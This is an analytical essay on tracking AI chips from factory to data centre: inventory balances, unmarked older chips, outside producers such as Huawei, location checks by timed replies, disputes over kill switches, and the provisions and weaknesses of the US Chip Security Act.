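Radiation reveals nuclear material inside a container, but chips have no comparable signature, so inspectors have to rely on records of which chips should be there. These records are most reliable if they begin in the factory, before any buyer has had a chance to hide any.

TSMC makes chips on round silicon wafers 30 centimetres across, and roughly 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on one wafer. Workers then cut the wafer up, test the chips and package the good ones with memory. Another company mounts the packages on boards and builds the servers. At each handover, the sender and the receiver would both record the serial numbers, so that inspectors could compare the two lists. Inspectors could also check the books of each plant:

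chips unaccounted for = opening stock + received or made − shipped − scrapped − closing stock

For example, a packaging plant might start the month with 2,000 chips, receive 60,000, ship 55,000, scrap 4,000 and have 2,900 left:

2,000 + 60,000 − 55,000 − 4,000 − 2,900 = 100

Someone would have to explain what happened to those 100 chips.

The IAEA uses the same arithmetic for nuclear material, but the result is less certain because plutonium passes through a plant as liquid or powder and every measurement has an error. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Chips can be counted individually, so their records should balance exactly.

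Scrap is the weak point in a manufacturer's records, because many chips fail their tests and manufacturers keep the failure rate secret. If a plant makes a million chips a year and reports that 30 per cent failed when only 29 per cent did, 10,000 working chips are missing from the records. A failed chip may also still be useful. Nvidia sells chips with a few faulty units disabled, and a dishonest manager could do the same with supposed scrap. Inspectors would have to count chips from the wafer stage onward and watch the rejects being destroyed.

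Concentrated manufacturing makes this practical. A few plants need only a few teams of inspectors, and their suppliers' records provide an independent check. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the stacked memory that goes into AI chips, and an H200 uses six stacks. Suppose chip factories reported making one million H200s in a year, while the memory companies reported delivering 6.6 million stacks for them. The extra 600,000 stacks would be enough for another 100,000 chips. To hide those chips, the factories would need a memory supplier to falsify its records too.

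Tracking becomes harder after the first sale, because chips pass from a few manufacturers to thousands of owners, who resell, move and repair them. Export licences give the authorities some of the information they need. Martin reports that under BIS's November 2026 rules, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. But a licence records only where the chips are meant to go, so someone has to update the record after every later move, and someone else has to check the update.

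### Chips made before the rule

A rule for new chips does nothing about those already in use. Suppose that every new chip carries a signature from a certain date, that the installed stock doubles every D months, and that nobody retires an old chip. After t months the stock is 2^(t/D) times its original size, while the unmarked part is the same as before, so

unmarked share = 2^(−t/D)

In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months. The table also shows a slower rate, in case growth slackens. Its last column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips as the starting stock.

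| Time since the rule began | Unmarked share, doubling every 7 months | Unmarked share, doubling every 12 months | Unmarked chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 20.2 million |
| 1 year | 30% | 50% | 20.2 million |
| 2 years | 9% | 25% | 20.2 million |
| 3 years | 3% | 13% | 20.2 million |
| 5 years | 0.3% | 3% | 20.2 million |

The seven-month figure measures computing capacity, which grows faster than the number of chips because each generation is more powerful. The unmarked share of chips would therefore fall more slowly than the unmarked share of capacity.

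Whether the falling share is reassuring depends on what an agreement limits. If the aim is to stop one country from building a cluster much larger than anyone else's, old chips matter less each year. If the limit is 16 H100-equivalents, as in the MIRI draft treaty, the number of old chips matters more than their share. If each counts as one H100, 20.2 million old chips would be enough for more than 1.2 million clusters of that size.

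If one in ten of the remaining old chips failed each year, about 12 million of the 20.2 million would still work after five years. Many owners would sell theirs before they failed, because newer chips do more computing per unit of electricity. Someone who wanted an unregistered cluster could then buy the old chips cheaply. The explosives convention gave states fifteen years to deal with old military stocks, which would be a very long time in computing.

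A software update could bring some older chips into the system. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defends a bill in the US Congress that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The fund agrees with IAPS that an update could add timed replies to chips such as the H100. This is less certain for earlier chips, such as the A100 and V100, because Nvidia introduced its current form of remote attestation with the H100's generation.

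An update also works only if the owner installs it. The fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone, and the people who now hold those chips have no reason to make them traceable. Nvidia could include the update in every future driver, so that anyone who wanted the latest software had to accept it, but the old drivers would keep working. Inspectors would have to rely on declarations and visits for chips whose owners refuse the update. The update would still narrow the search, since inspectors would no longer have to look for the chips that respond.

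### Producers outside the arrangement

A company that has not joined an agreement can sell chips that never produce a digital signature. Huawei, a Chinese company, designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and a Chinese factory makes most of them, so an American export rule does not reach them. Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem because plutonium emits detectable radiation whoever makes it, even North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

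Even a small outside producer changes the calculation for old stock. If a share p of all new computing capacity comes from outside, then

unmarked share = 2^(−t/D) + p × (1 − 2^(−t/D))

If p, the unmarked share of new capacity, is 5 per cent and total capacity doubles every seven months, the unmarked share of all capacity after three years is about 8 per cent. It would be 3 per cent if all new chips were marked. The share also never falls below 5 per cent, and the amount of unmarked capacity grows instead of staying constant. After three years total capacity has grown 35-fold, and 5 per cent of that growth is 1.7 times the original stock. Together with the old chips, that makes 2.7 times as much unmarked capacity as at the start.

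The Chip Security Act was drafted with this problem in mind. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version that the Act's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered for the defence bill in June 2026, would require the Secretary of Commerce to assess each year how well foreign AI chips compete with American ones. The Secretary could then waive the Act's requirements only after finding that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with the foreign chips outside the rule. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. A waiver would protect American sales but end the marking of American chips, leaving inspectors with even less information.

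Another response is to stop outsiders from making many chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes two bills that would accompany the Chip Security Act. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their controls. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

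With fewer machines, China would make fewer unmarked chips, at least for some years. But the bills would also give China more reason to build its own industry, and no reason to add a signature that American officials could check. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections in July, when the three bills moved towards the Senate's defence bill. An agreement covering Chinese chips would need China's consent, which export controls cannot secure.

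American companies worry about losing customers elsewhere too. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, argues that tracking requirements could make American chip companies less competitive. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a government unable to track chips must either restrict exports to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, and that such restrictions push buyers towards Chinese alternatives. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Representative Huizenga's office, likewise suggests that better checks could allow larger shipments to more countries. This argument is sound if customers mainly want faster approval, but weaker if they think the check gives the United States some control over their computers.

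### Who controls the reply

China raised that fear publicly on 31 July 2025. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of back doors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's location tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

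Nvidia denied the accusation and argued against adding such features in future. It said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia's main technical argument was that hackers could find and use any such feature, whatever its designers' intentions.

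The argument is strong against a secret kill switch and much weaker against a timed reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the timed reply's software would not read the chip's data or affect its calculations, and would use channels that operators already rely on for attestation. The fund also rejects a comparison with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that the government dropped after fierce opposition. The Clipper chip had a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages, while a timed reply reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing.

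The fund is less convincing about precision. It says the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Under the fibre rule, that requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so the trusted server would have to be very close to the chip. The Tokyo chip in the IAPS example took 9.3 milliseconds to reply.

Feasibility has become less of an obstacle than the Semiconductor Industry Association suggested in March 2026. According to the fund, trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The fund objects that this is circular, because validation on that scale requires deployment. Starting the requirement in a few countries would avoid this problem, and the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce do that. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes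 Nvidia's November 2026 compliance programme, which makes Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, as a departure from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

The disagreement over control is harder to settle. The fund quotes Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". That should reassure a buyer but not an inspector, because a buyer who controls the software can turn it off. If the buyer can't turn it off, someone else controls a function on the chip, and the buyer has reason to be concerned.

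Much of Nvidia's power over its chips comes from the key with which it signs new firmware, because the chips accept only firmware that carries a valid signature. The private key inside each chip can only sign replies, so it gives nobody control over the chip. Anyone who held the firmware key, or could order Nvidia to use it, could write firmware that stops a chip from working in a particular country. The owner would still have to install it, but owners regularly install updates to repair security flaws. Nvidia has this power with or without location checks, so the checks add little to the technical risk. But they could make a government more inclined to use the power, since it would know which chips were in the wrong place.

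Representative Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill next year that would go further than tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. To a foreign owner, a refused licence would look much like a kill switch. China's accusation about the H20 remains unproven, but its concern about where tracking could lead is reasonable.

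The records also give their keeper an advantage. A list of every chip's location would show a rival where a country's most important data centres are, including any that its armed forces use. And if only Nvidia kept the list of public keys, it could add a key for a chip that didn't exist or leave out a real chip's key, so China would have to trust an American company.

Two rival states could reduce some of these risks. Their inspectors could attend enrolment together at the factory, and each state could keep its own copy of the public keys. Each could also run its own servers to check signatures, since checking requires no secret. Publishing the software would let buyers see what it collects. Martin notes that Fleet Intelligence is open source, though this does not reveal the firmware inside the chip. A state that still distrusted the firmware could keep its chips offline and accept inspectors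 instead.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would be the first American law to require a way of checking where exported AI chips are. Huizenga introduced it in the House of Representatives in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July, senators planned to add it and the two companion bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

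The bills' chances improved in the autumn. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quotes lawmakers and advocates who thought allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made Congress more likely to act. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The same day, Huang acknowledged at a hearing of Scott's committee that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. As of 4 December 2026, the negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

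The June version gives the Secretary of Commerce several ways to meet the requirement:

- Inspectors periodically audit or count the chips at the approved site.
- An American company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable periodically certifies that all the chips are accounted for. An American company has to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
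- Trusted servers locate the chips by timing their replies.

The bill calls the company's certificate an "attestation", but no chip has to sign anything. The Secretary can choose different methods for different regions and companies. This flexibility addresses the industry's objection that many data centres have no internet connection, because audits work without one. It also means that the law could take full effect without any chip proving its own location.

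Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the word "periodic" because owners who know when an audit is coming can prepare for it, as the alleged use of dummy servers illustrates. Nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or on short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the gap is clear from the June text, which neither requires surprise audits nor prevents the Secretary from ordering them.

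The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The last column assumes that this happens on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable methods | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rules, with checks required for exported chips | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger methods | 2 years | End of 2028 |
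| Stronger methods required, if the Secretary so decides | 2 years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

Rehman notes that the May 2025 version required the first checks within 180 days rather than a year. If exports grow as fast as the world's computing capacity, doubling every seven months, the extra half-year would leave about 1.8 times as much unchecked capacity abroad when the rule begins. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so an older chip that stays with the same owner in the same foreign data centre would not be covered.

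The bill has also become weaker on chips that stop responding. In the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. In the June text, the rule only "may include" that duty, and owners would get reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism. Without the duty, BIS might never learn that a chip had stopped responding.

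The registry is optional too. The Secretary may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and may require designers, manufacturers and sellers to supply the information. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify a later treaty. This is the most important of these criticisms, because a missing reply means little without a record. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund assures critics that location data would stay with companies unless the companies found evidence of diversion or tampering, but under the June text the government could collect the data without such evidence.

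The June wording of the bill does not forbid kill switches, although the fund says it does. It states that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area.) Similar wording covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The bill would therefore not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch, and it leaves the Secretary's powers under other laws intact. A foreign buyer who wanted a guarantee against kill switches would need a stronger clause.

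The same list of exclusions exempts all chips inside the United States. That makes sense for a law against smuggling, whose aim Senator Elizabeth Warren summarized as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". But an agreement between countries would have to be mutual. China would be unlikely to let American officials check chips on its territory while the United States, which has the most AI chips, left its own unmarked.
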